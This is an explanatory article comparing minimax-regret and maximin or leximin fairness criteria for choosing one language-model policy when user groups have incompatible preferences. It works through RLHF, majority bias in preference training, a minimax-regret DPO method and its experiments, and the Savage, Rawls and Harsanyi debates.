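# Regret-based and level-based fairness for one AI model serving groups with incompatible wants

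## One model, several groups, and how to measure what each gets

Regret-based and level-based fairness are two families of rules for choosing how one AI model behaves when groups of its users want different things from it. Under a regret-based rule, the developer compares what each group gets with the best that group could have had from the same model. Under a level-based rule, the developer compares only how good the results are for each group. Statisticians, economists and philosophers worked on both ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. Both ideas are now relevant to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, because developers tune these models on many people's preferences and then often give all users the same default behaviour.

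Suppose a user with little saved and no new job lined up has a bad day at work and asks an assistant to write a resignation letter, effective immediately. The assistant could first go through savings, health insurance and the option of a leave of absence, or it could just write the letter. Some people would find the first response patronising, and others would find the second careless. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) put this dilemma and nine others to adults in the United States and analysed 1,649 sets of answers. They classed the first response as helpfulness and the second as respect for autonomy. Across the ten dilemmas, 18.1% of participants ranked helpfulness highest among five values and 19.2% ranked autonomy highest, so either default would go against a sizeable group.

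### Why one policy may have to serve everyone

One remedy is to let users choose how the model behaves. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, a post about the company's published rules for its models, describes most of those rules as guidelines that users and developers can override. The model still needs a default, though, and Mitic and colleagues argue that the median user gets that default, since changing it requires knowing what to ask for.

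Developers often do not know which type of user is asking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that the developer then needs a single policy (a rule giving the probability of each response to a request). They add that one policy may be preferable anyway where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, note that a separate model for each group may also cost much more to store, deploy and run.

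One argument for giving every group the same policy is that the developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to. This argument is weaker than it used to be, because assistants with accounts keep custom instructions and memory. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses such information to serve different groups differently. Even so, any group a developer can identify may contain people who disagree, and they would still have to share one policy.

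### Incompatible wants and ordinary mistakes

Disagreement in the data does not by itself prove that people want incompatible things. More or better data will settle the matter if all users want the same response and the developer merely does not know which, but not if their best responses exclude each other. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction for annotators, the people developers pay to judge responses. It treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and as signal when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

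*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the disagreement between annotators is signal. It uses two collections of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of responses, with each pair judged by three to five annotators. Leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators had opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers then coded samples by hand for the causes of disagreement. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Over 75% of disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

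That last figure probably overstates the share of true conflicts. An unclear prompt played a part in about a fifth of cases, and a clarifying question might satisfy everyone in those cases. A stricter count may be more accurate. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, each response had at least one annotator who preferred it by a significant margin, so either choice would disappoint someone.

### How developers train on preferences

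The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a function that scores each response, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly.

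To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores:

P(y chosen over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Here r(y) is the score of response y. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The reward model gives each response one score, whoever is judging, so the method treats annotators as interchangeable.

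A developer who simply maximised the score would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same language model before this stage of training. The developer maximises

(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

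### Levels, optima and regrets

From here on, a group is a set of users who share one utility, a number for how good a response is for them. This is a simplification, since members of real groups differ. A mixture (or lottery) is a policy that gives each of several responses with a fixed probability. Each user gets one of these responses, not a blend of them. A compromise response would count as a separate response with its own utilities.

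A group's level under policy π is the average utility it gets from the responses, weighted by how often the policy gives them:

uᵢ(π) = Σ π(y) · uᵢ(y)

The sum runs over all responses y. If Π is the set of policies that the developer allows, and there are n groups, the feasible set contains every combination of levels that some allowed policy can produce:

F = { (u₁(π), …, uₙ(π)) : π in Π }

The group optimum Mᵢ is the highest level that group i could get from any policy in Π, and its regret is the distance from there down to its actual level:

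Rᵢ(π) = Mᵢ − uᵢ(π)

Some criteria also need a fallback dᵢ, what the group gets if the groups don't agree on a shared policy. In that case, the group might be left with the untuned reference model or no assistant. The group's gain is uᵢ(π) − dᵢ, and its relative regret is Rᵢ(π) / (Mᵢ − dᵢ), the fraction of its possible gain that it misses.

Other fields use "regret" in senses that do not apply here. In online learning it usually means the loss a learner accumulates over many rounds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work on automated auctions in which regret is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting.

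The running example has two groups, A and B, and two responses, a and b. Response a is worth 9 to A and 0 to B, and response b is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. The model gives a with probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and gives b otherwise. Both groups' fallbacks are 0. The group optima are then 9 for A and 1 for B.

| Probability of a | Level of A | Level of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
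|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 9p | 1 − p | 9(1 − p) | p |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The feasible set is the straight line from (9, 0) to (0, 1). Any move along this line helps one group and hurts the other, with B gaining one unit for every nine that A loses.

Each group's optimum depends on which policies the developer allows. Brodkey and colleagues allow only mixtures within a fixed KL distance of a reference mixture, 0.5 in their experiments, and use each group's best result within that limit as its benchmark. With an even reference mixture over two responses, that limit would keep p between roughly 0.05 and 0.95. A's optimum would drop from 9 to about 8.57, and its regret at p = 0.5 would drop from 4.5 to about 4.07, even though A would get the same result as before. They also compare the benchmark with the level by dividing one by the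 other, whereas regret is the difference between them.

### Average welfare as the baseline

The simplest way to choose p is to maximise average utility. With groups of equal size the average is

(9p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 0.5 + 4p

The average is largest at p = 1, where it is 4.5, with A getting 9 and B getting 0. If the developer could tell the groups apart and serve each its favourite, the average would be 5. Having to share therefore lowers the average by half a unit, and all of that loss falls on B.

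In this example, a is worth nine times as much to A as b is to B, so average welfare favours b only if B makes up more than nine tenths of users. Maximising the average gives B nothing below that share and A nothing above it. It can lead to a mixture only when B's share is exactly nine tenths.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average as the natural goal for a single policy, partly because of what comparison data can identify and partly because any other weighted sum would count some people more than others, which needs a strong justification. They accept that the choice is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The calculation makes the large assumption that A's 9 and B's 1 are on the same scale.

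### Why pooled training tends to follow majorities

Preference training does not reliably maximize even average utility. Suppose that 60% of users belong to B and 40% to A, that each user always picks the response they find better, and that the developer pools their choices. Response b then wins 60% of the comparisons. The best-fitting reward model scores b above a by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and A's much stronger preference does not affect this gap. With no penalty, the policy that maximizes the learned reward is p = 0, which gives an average utility of 0.6 per user, while p = 1 would give 3.6.

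Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a 51–49 split to show that without a penalty, even a narrow majority gets its response every time. The penalty reduces this effect. In the running example, with an even reference mixture, β = 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split, while β = 0.1 would give b about 98% of the time. But the penalty also makes the result reflect the reference model's biases, and Xiao and colleagues show that minority preferences can still almost disappear in some cases.

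The people who lose out may have the most at stake. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained assistant mentions it less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

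Zhao and colleagues built an artificial population in which two preference styles together covered 85% of users and three others covered 5% each. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model correctly predicted 78.8% of the majority users' choices but only 31.5% of the minority users' choices, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On a second dataset the gap was smaller, with 87.9% accuracy for the majority and 56.7% for the minority.

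Brodkey and colleagues measured welfare directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Compared with an even mix of the four, two learning algorithms that served everyone the same mixture raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. The ratings came from real people, but coffee is very different from chatbot responses.

Standard training strictly follows the majority only when there are two responses. With more, the learned scores rank responses by how often each would beat another response drawn at random, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for an idealised case. This ranking can favour a bland compromise. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups, where one strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones and one mildly prefers medium length. Standard training favours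 medium, although long and short both have higher average utility.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters overall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue that because standard methods assume a single preference model, it is not clear that they satisfy users even on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can come close to the best possible average when the training responses are distributed like the starting model's own outputs, and that the loss is moderate unless the two distributions differ greatly. This seems to count in RLHF's favour, but it is a result about averages, and in the running example the best possible average leaves B with nothing.

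### What a group gets and what it could have had

Anyone unhappy with that outcome has to decide which group has the stronger complaint, and the even mixture shows why this is hard. At p = 0.5, A's level and regret are both 4.5, and B's are both 0.5. B is far worse off by level, but A is far worse off by regret, because another policy would have given A 4.5 more units, while B misses only half a unit.

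The two measures also differ in that regret depends on responses the model could give but doesn't. Suppose the developer finds a third response, worth 12 to A and 0 to B, and decides not to use it. Both groups' levels stay the same, but A's optimum rises to 12 and its regret at the even mixture rises from 4.5 to 7.5. A now has a stronger claim on a regret-based view, because it could have had more, but not on a level-based view, because every user still gets the same responses.

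## Minimax regret: limiting the largest shortfall

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the policy that makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible:

minimise, over π in Π, the largest of R₁(π), …, Rₙ(π)

In the running example, A's regret is 9(1 − p) and B's is p. Raising p lowers A's regret and raises B's, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

9(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.9

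Both regrets are then 0.9. Any other mixture would give one group more regret. At p = 0.8, A's regret would be 1.8, and at p = 0.95, B's would be 0.95. Regrets aren't always equal, though. A third group that liked both responses equally would have no regret under any mixture.

At p = 0.9, A's level is 8.1 and B's is 0.1. If the groups are the same size, average utility is 4.1, compared with 4.5 when the model always gives a, the policy that maximises the average. Compared with that policy, B gains only 0.1 and A loses 0.9. B gets a tenth of what it could have had and A gets nine tenths, because regret is measured in units lost rather than fractions, and B had only one unit to lose.

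### From a ladder to public policy

Minimax regret comes from statistics, where it addresses how to choose when the outcome depends on an unknown state of the world and nobody can say how likely each state is. Abraham Wald had proposed picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, uses the example of a ladder to show what is wrong with Wald's rule.

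A person suspects that a ladder is defective. A new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and causes an injury worth −10 if it is defective. The worst outcome is −1 for buying and −10 for using, so under Wald's rule the person throws the old ladder away. The choice is the same even if free and reliable tests are available, because the best possible outcome with a defective ladder is −1, and only always buying a new one guarantees an outcome at least that good.

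Savage's remedy was to compare each outcome with the best one available in the same state. He called the gap "loss" because he found the word "regret" too emotional.

| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of buying a new one | −1 | −1 |
| Outcome of using the old one | −10 | 1 |
| Regret of buying a new one | 0 | 2 |
| Regret of using the old one | 9 | 0 |

Regret excludes any loss that nobody could avoid. With a reliable test, the person can keep regret close to zero in both states by using the ladder if it passes and replacing it if it fails.

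Economists later applied the rule to public policy. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) traces this work to a 2004 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose an existing job programme gets 60% of its participants into work, and a new one might get anywhere from 20% to 90%. Moving everyone to the new programme risks a regret of 40 percentage points, and moving nobody risks 30. Moving three people in seven limits the largest possible regret to about 17 points.

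Regret in this literature is measured for the population as a whole, not for each person affected by such a policy. Opocher defines it as the gap between the population's welfare under the best policy and its welfare under the chosen one. This definition doesn't count regret separately for people whom the best policy would harm, so Manski's use of the rule doesn't show that it is a fair way to treat groups.

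### The axioms that separate the two rules

If groups take the place of states, Wald's rule becomes maximin welfare, the main level-based criterion. Theorists have worked out exactly which principles, or axioms, separate it from minimax regret. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) began this work, and *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) extended it. In the later paper, the two rules share six axioms. Two are technical requirements that the rule rank all the options consistently and that tiny changes in outcomes not cause sudden reversals. The other four have a natural meaning for groups.

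| Axiom | With unknown states | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | An option that is better in every state is better | A policy that is better for every group is better |
| Symmetry | The names of the states don't matter | No group counts for more because of who its members are |
| Column duplication | Listing the same state twice changes nothing | Splitting a group into two identical ones changes nothing |
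| Convexity | A coin flip between two equally good options is at least as good as either | A lottery between two equally good policies is at least as good as either |

Wald's rule and minimax regret differ on two further axioms. Adding a new option never changes how the existing ones rank under Wald's rule, but it can under minimax regret if the new option beats all of them in some state.

The other axiom, independence, concerns things the choice can't affect. Suppose a safety rule fixes the model's response to half of all requests, and that response is worth 5 to A and nothing to B. Minimax regret still gives p = 0.9 for the remaining half, because the fixed part adds the same amount to what A gets and to the most it could have got. Wald's rule would ignore the fixed part only if it were equally good for both groups.

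Independence is very plausible when the states are unknown, since there is little point in worrying about what no choice can change, but it is more doubtful when applied to groups. The safety rule already makes A better off, and many people would count that as a reason to favour B in the other half.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought several sets of axioms for minimax regret into one framework. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes eight axioms by Stoye that only minimax regret satisfies. These axioms apply to the choice made from each set of options rather than to one fixed ranking, because the ranking can change when the set of options changes. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes the same approach for the same reason.

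According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Stoye adds a symmetry axiom to nine others to single out minimax regret without probabilities. When the states are unknown, symmetry expresses ignorance, since nobody has grounds for thinking one state more likely than another. This justification may not apply to groups, because a developer often knows that one group is larger than another.

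### Replacing unknown states with real groups

Savage extended minimax regret from states of the world to people. He imagined a group, such as a jury, whose members want the same outcomes but disagree about the facts. Each member's loss is how far the chosen option falls short, by that member's own estimate, of the one they think best. Savage suggested choosing the option that makes the largest of these losses as small as possible. If that loss is small, he argued, no member will think the choice a serious mistake. Any alternative would give someone a loss at least as large. The losses are also often equal, which may make the choice seem fair.

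Evidence can make such disagreements almost harmless. In one of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. They must place a single joint bet on the result. Without evidence, they can't reduce the largest loss below 0.5. If they agree to bet on whichever side wins a random sample of 1,001 ballots, the largest loss falls to about 0.0008, because each expects the sample to favor his side.

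Groups A and B want different things, so collecting more preference data won't bring both their regrets below 0.9. Savage found the rule most acceptable when the largest loss is small, but 0.9 is nearly everything B could have gained. His jurors also share one utility function, so their losses are automatically in the same units, which isn't true of A and B.

Another difference is that only one state of the world occurs, while all the groups exist. Opocher suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for wrong decisions. Suppose the developer had to compensate one user from each group. At p = 0.9, it would owe each of them 0.9, or 1.8 in total. At p = 1, it would owe 1 to the user from B and nothing to the user from A. If A and B were possible states of the world, the developer would owe only one of these amounts, and p = 0.9 would be the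 safer choice because the most it could owe is 0.9 instead of 1. With real groups, the developer owes both amounts, and the policy with the smaller maximum regret requires more total compensation.

The developer can also usually estimate how large the groups are, whereas the rule was meant for cases with no usable probabilities. Savage illustrates the problem of using it when people have a good idea of the odds with an offer to bet, at even money, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, people would flip a coin to decide whether to accept, though hardly anyone in 1954 would have thought the bet a good one. Likewise, if 999 users want one response, one user wants another, and all of them care equally, the rule splits the responses evenly.

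Savage called the group version "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason. He also worried that members would misreport their views to sway the result. By 1971 he was listing minimax rules in general among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

One common objection to minimax rules, that the worst case may be far-fetched, is weaker for groups because their worst case involves actual people. Opocher acknowledges that in policy choice the worst case often is far-fetched.

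For a single request, the analogy with unknown states is close, because the developer doesn't know which group the user belongs to and only one regret will occur. Over millions of requests, though, every group appears, in shares the developer can measure. A supporter of minimax regret therefore can't cite ignorance as a reason to disregard those shares, and needs a moral argument instead.

### The case for judging each group by its own best

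The moral argument starts from what a group can reasonably complain about. Suppose the model handles one group's language so badly that no available policy could give that group a level above 2, while another group could get 8. The deployed policy gives the first group 2 and the second 7. The first group is far worse off by level, but it is getting the best the developer could offer, and nobody is to blame for that limit. The second group can reasonably complain, because another available policy would have served it better.

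On this view, a group can complain about the developer's choice of policy only over something that choice could have changed. Each group's complaint is measured against what was possible for that group, and the developer should make the strongest complaint as weak as possible. This avoids the problem with the ladder, where one bad state that nobody could improve settled the decision. The low ceiling is still a reason to build a better model, but that is a separate decision. The argument is less convincing if the ceiling is low because the developer collected little data in that language.

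*Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) makes a related argument about AI training in a case with two users and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for user 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Utility for user 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Lowest utility | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Regret of user 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
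| Regret of user 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 0.01 | 9 |

Maximin picks response 3 and minimax regret picks response 2. Allowing mixtures barely changes the minimax regret choice, because the model would give response 3 only about once in 900 requests. User 1 hardly cares which response the model gives, while user 2 cares a great deal, and the researchers conclude that response 2 is better.

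The example works, but their explanation of it is wrong. Maximin chooses response 3 over response 2 because user 1, who has the lower utility under both, gains 0.01 from the switch. They write that it chooses response 3 to maximise user 2's reward, but user 2 gets 1 from response 3 and would get 10 from response 2. The correct explanation makes their point stronger, since user 2 loses 9 units so that user 1 can gain 0.01.

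The argument requires both users' numbers to be on the same scale, because "nearly indifferent" means little otherwise. A defender of maximin could also reply that if these numbers measure how well people are doing, someone at 0.02 is in a very bad position, and even a tiny improvement for them should come first. That reply is harder to accept if the numbers only measure how much each user likes a chatbot's response. Chidambaram and colleagues add the technical argument that preference data determine each user's scores only up to an added constant, which cancels out of regret.

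### Minimax regret as a game

The calculation of p = 0.9 relied on having only two groups and two responses. For larger problems, it helps to treat the choice as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The developer chooses a response, an adversary chooses a group, and the developer loses an amount equal to that group's regret. Savage pointed out this parallel with John von Neumann's theory of games.

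| | Adversary picks A | Adversary picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer picks a | 0 | 1 |
| Developer picks b | 9 | 0 |

Both players can randomise. If the developer picks a with probability p and the adversary picks A with probability q, the average payment is

q · 9(1 − p) + (1 − q) · p

If the developer chooses p = 0.9, the average payment is 0.9 for any q. If the adversary chooses q = 0.1, the average payment is 0.9 for any p. Neither can guarantee a better average, so 0.9 is the value of the game. Von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value.

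We can also read the adversary's probabilities as weights on the groups. With a weight of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, both responses have the same weighted average utility, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. So p = 0.9 is one of the policies that would maximise average utility if 90% of users belonged to B, whatever B's real share is.

The adversary is only a mathematical device. Savage complained about people who took minimax reasoning to assume that nature is malevolent. The device also suggests a practical way to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The developer starts with equal weights on the groups, trains a policy for those weights, raises the weights of the groups with the most regret, and repeats.

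### Finding the groups and training one model

Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) use this procedure to train language models. Their method doesn't require knowing in advance which annotators belong together. The work appeared in 2024 and in a longer version in 2025, before they published it in 2026 at AISTATS, a machine learning conference.

It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without first training a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so a response scores highly if training has made it much more likely than it was in the reference model.

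In the 2025 version, Chidambaram and colleagues first sort the annotators into K types. They start with K copies of the model and assume that all types are equally common. They then alternate between two steps:

- For each annotator, they estimate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's current share of annotators, multiplied by the probability that the type's model gives to all of the annotator's choices.
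- They update each type's share and retrain its model on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator has made three choices. The first type's model gives each choice a probability of 0.8, and the second type's model gives each 0.5. The products are 0.512 and 0.125, so the annotator belongs to the first type with a probability of about 80%. Their choices then count for 80% in training the first model and 20% in the second. This is called soft clustering, because nobody is assigned wholly to one type. If each annotator makes only one choice, the researchers show that the choice should be among at least three responses for the types to be recoverable.

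The result is one model per type, and the next step is to produce a single model for everyone. A type's regret is its own model's average score minus the shared model's average score, with both scored by the type's own model. The benchmark is therefore a model trained for that type with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, rather than the best possible response. A shared model can occasionally beat this benchmark, in which case the method counts the regret as zero rather than negative.

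The paper describes three ways to minimise the largest regret. One trains a new model directly on that goal, which takes a lot of computing. Another only mixes the K existing models, which makes the problem the kind of game described above, where the developer chooses the mixing weights and the adversary chooses a type. The adversary can also choose an imaginary type with zero regret, so that a negative regret can't reduce the developer's loss.

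The experiments with language models use a third approach, which needs less computation. It trains a single model on all the choices, giving more weight to annotators whose types currently have the most regret, and updates these weights over 20 rounds. The first stage estimates how common each type is, but the second stage's objective does not use those estimates.

### How well the method works

The 2025 version tests the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using simulated annotators and two datasets. The first, GlobalOpinionQA, contains polling results by country. The researchers created annotators who answered as people had in Britain (a 15% share), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). The second contains 990 phrases scored for personality traits, such as "act wild and crazy" for extraversion. The researchers invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and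 simulated which phrases each would choose.

They compared their method with uniform mixing, which uses the separate models equally often, and with ordinary DPO trained on everyone's combined choices. The table gives the regret of each of the four types on each dataset.

| Type | Minimax regret | Uniform mixing | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling data: Britain | 0 | 2.84 | 0.78 |
| Polling data: Indonesia | 0 | 2.61 | 0 |
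| Polling data: Mexico | 1.73 | 3.54 | 3.18 |
| Polling data: Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Largest on polling data** | **1.73** | **3.54** | **3.18** |
| Personality data: type 1 | 0 | 5.98 | 0 |
| Personality data: type 2 | 3.44 | 6.26 | 4.14 |
| Personality data: type 3 | 0 | 4.44 | 0 |
| Personality data: type 4 | 1.74 | 4.80 | 1.46 |
| **Largest on personality data** | **3.44** | **6.26** | **4.14** |

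The largest regret was 46% lower than with ordinary DPO on the polling data, but only 17% lower on the personality data. The researchers describe the personality result as "almost halving" regret, which is true only compared with uniform mixing. Uniform mixing is a weak baseline, because ordinary DPO did at least as well for every type on both datasets.

Under ordinary training, Mexico had the largest regret with 30% of annotators, while Indonesia had none with 20%, so the smallest group was not the one that lost out. With the new method, Mexico's regret fell and no other country's rose above zero. Another country may still have become worse off, because regrets below zero count as zero. A country could have gone from well above its benchmark to just level with it, and the loss would not appear in the table. It is also odd for one model to leave three of four groups with no regret if their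 wants conflict. Perhaps the countries' wants were mostly compatible, or the separate models were poor benchmarks.

The personality results are also limited because they measure regret for the four clusters that the algorithm found, not for the three personalities that the researchers had created. The clustering was far from perfect, since models trained with the true labels predicted 71–77% of each personality's choices, while the best of the models from soft clustering predicted only 58–63%. If the clusters mix different people, a low regret for every cluster doesn't guarantee a low regret for every real group.

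More fundamentally, the evaluation measures maximum regret, which the method was trained to minimise. Neither comparison method was designed to minimise it, so it would have been surprising if the method had lost. The results show that the training works, at least roughly, but not that people would be more satisfied with the resulting model or think it fairer.

A comparison with maximin would be more informative, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version includes one, and the abstract of the 2026 publication doesn't mention one. The researchers contrast the two criteria only in words.

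The experiment in the 2024 version could not have distinguished minimax regret from maximin. It had three possible responses and 200 simulated annotators in three groups (53.5%, 33.5% and 13%). Each group wanted a different response, worth about 15 to it on average, and got nothing from the other two. Ordinary DPO gave the largest group what it wanted and left the others with the maximum regret. The new method gave each response about a third of the time, so every group had a regret of about 10. Average utility would have fallen from about 8 to 5, and the policy would have ended up close to the even mixture it started from. Maximin would have chosen the same policy, because when each group's preferred response is worth the same to it, the group with the largest regret also has the lowest utility.

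## Maximin welfare: raising the worst-off group

Under maximin welfare, the developer chooses the policy whose lowest group level is as high as possible:

maximise, over π in Π, the smallest of u₁(π), …, uₙ(π)

This is Wald's rule with groups in place of unknown states. In the running example, A's level is 9p and B's is 1 − p. Raising p helps A and hurts B, so the lower of the two levels is highest where they are equal:

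9p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.1

Both levels are then 0.9. Minimax regret gave p = 0.9, so the two criteria recommend nearly opposite policies for the same two groups.

| Policy | Level of A | Level of B | Regret of A | Regret of B | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average (p = 1) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Minimax regret (p = 0.9) | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Maximin (p = 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

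Maximin equalizes the groups' expected welfare, so group A gets its favourite response in only one request in ten. A gets nine times as much from its favourite as B gets from its own, so A needs it less often to reach the same welfare. If each group wants a different response, worth Mᵢ to group i and nothing to the others, maximin gives each response a probability proportional to 1/Mᵢ. With three groups whose favourites are worth 2, 4 and 4, the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, and every group's expected welfare is 1.

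A gets 7.2 units less under the maximin policy than under the minimax regret policy, and B gets 0.8 more. As in the earlier example with two users, this tradeoff is easier to justify if low numbers mean that people are badly off.

### Leximin

Maximin can produce ties. In the previous section's example, no policy could raise one group above 2. If two policies both give that group 2, maximin ranks them equally, even if one gives a second group 8 and the other gives it 3. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest levels, then the third-lowest, and so on, so it ranks the policy that gives the second group 8 higher.

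Leximin avoids this kind of waste, but only when the lowest levels are exactly equal. Otherwise, under both maximin and leximin, no gain to a better-off group can make up for any loss to the worst-off one. For example, both rules favor a policy that gives the two groups 2 and 8 over one that gives them 1.9 and 100.

### Rawls's case and its scope

The best-known defence of maximin as a principle of fairness comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. To break ties, he favoured leximin.

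Rawls thought this much caution was reasonable only in special circumstances, which he believed hold behind the veil of ignorance: people have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the alternatives could turn out to be intolerable. He added that people shouldn't agree to terms they couldn't live with if they turned out to be the losers.

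Rawls also limited what the principle covers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, it applies to income, wealth, powers and prerogatives, and it comes after basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls measured advantage in primary goods, which people need whatever their aims in life, rather than in satisfaction. The principle governs a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. It compares representative members of social positions, as Shenoy and Martin note, so Rawls did at least reason about groups.

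Most disagreements about an assistant's behaviour fall well outside this scope. Whether it offers unrequested advice before writing a resignation letter, for example, has little effect on anyone's share of primary goods. The special circumstances are mostly missing too, since a developer can estimate the size of each group, users may care a lot about quality above the minimum, and few possible outcomes are intolerable. Rawls's argument fits better where an assistant affects people's opportunities, as with the admissions assistant that mentions the Pell Grant less often.

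Rawls's argument is also separate from Wald's. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls called the equity criterion and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and said his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. Savage's ladder therefore doesn't refute maximin as a principle of fairness.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil of ignorance but thought that people behind it would not choose maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he remarks that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however small the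 risk of a crash and however good the Chicago job.

In Harsanyi's alternative, a person behind the veil has a 1/n chance of being each of the n members of society. A rational person would then choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility, which equals society's average utility. With equal-sized groups in the running example, p = 1 gives an even chance of 9 or 0, averaging 4.5, while maximin guarantees 0.9. Harsanyi argues that choosing the 0.9 amounts to treating it as almost certain that one will be the worst-off person, and that nothing could justify this belief.

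Harsanyi's utilities already reflect a person's attitude to risk, so caution gives that person no further reason to prefer the certain 0.9. He uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which economists derive from people's choices between gambles. If 9 and 0 are utilities of this kind, an even chance of them is by definition as good for that person as a certain 4.5. Rawls objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these choices show how much things matter to people, since someone who takes large risks to get a university education must want one very badly. Reward models learn from choices between responses, not between gambles, so they don't produce utilities of this kind, and Harsanyi's argument can't simply be applied to their scores.

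Harsanyi also gives examples without a veil. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do the other patient far more good. The running example has the same structure, since B gains little and A loses a lot.

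### Replies to Harsanyi

Rawls rejected Harsanyi's assumption that someone behind the veil of ignorance has an equal chance of being anyone, because no evidence supports it. Harsanyi answered that people can't avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. If you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, your choice shows which result you think is at least as likely as the other. This dispute matters less for a developer, who can measure group sizes. As with minimax regret, disregarding group sizes requires a moral reason.

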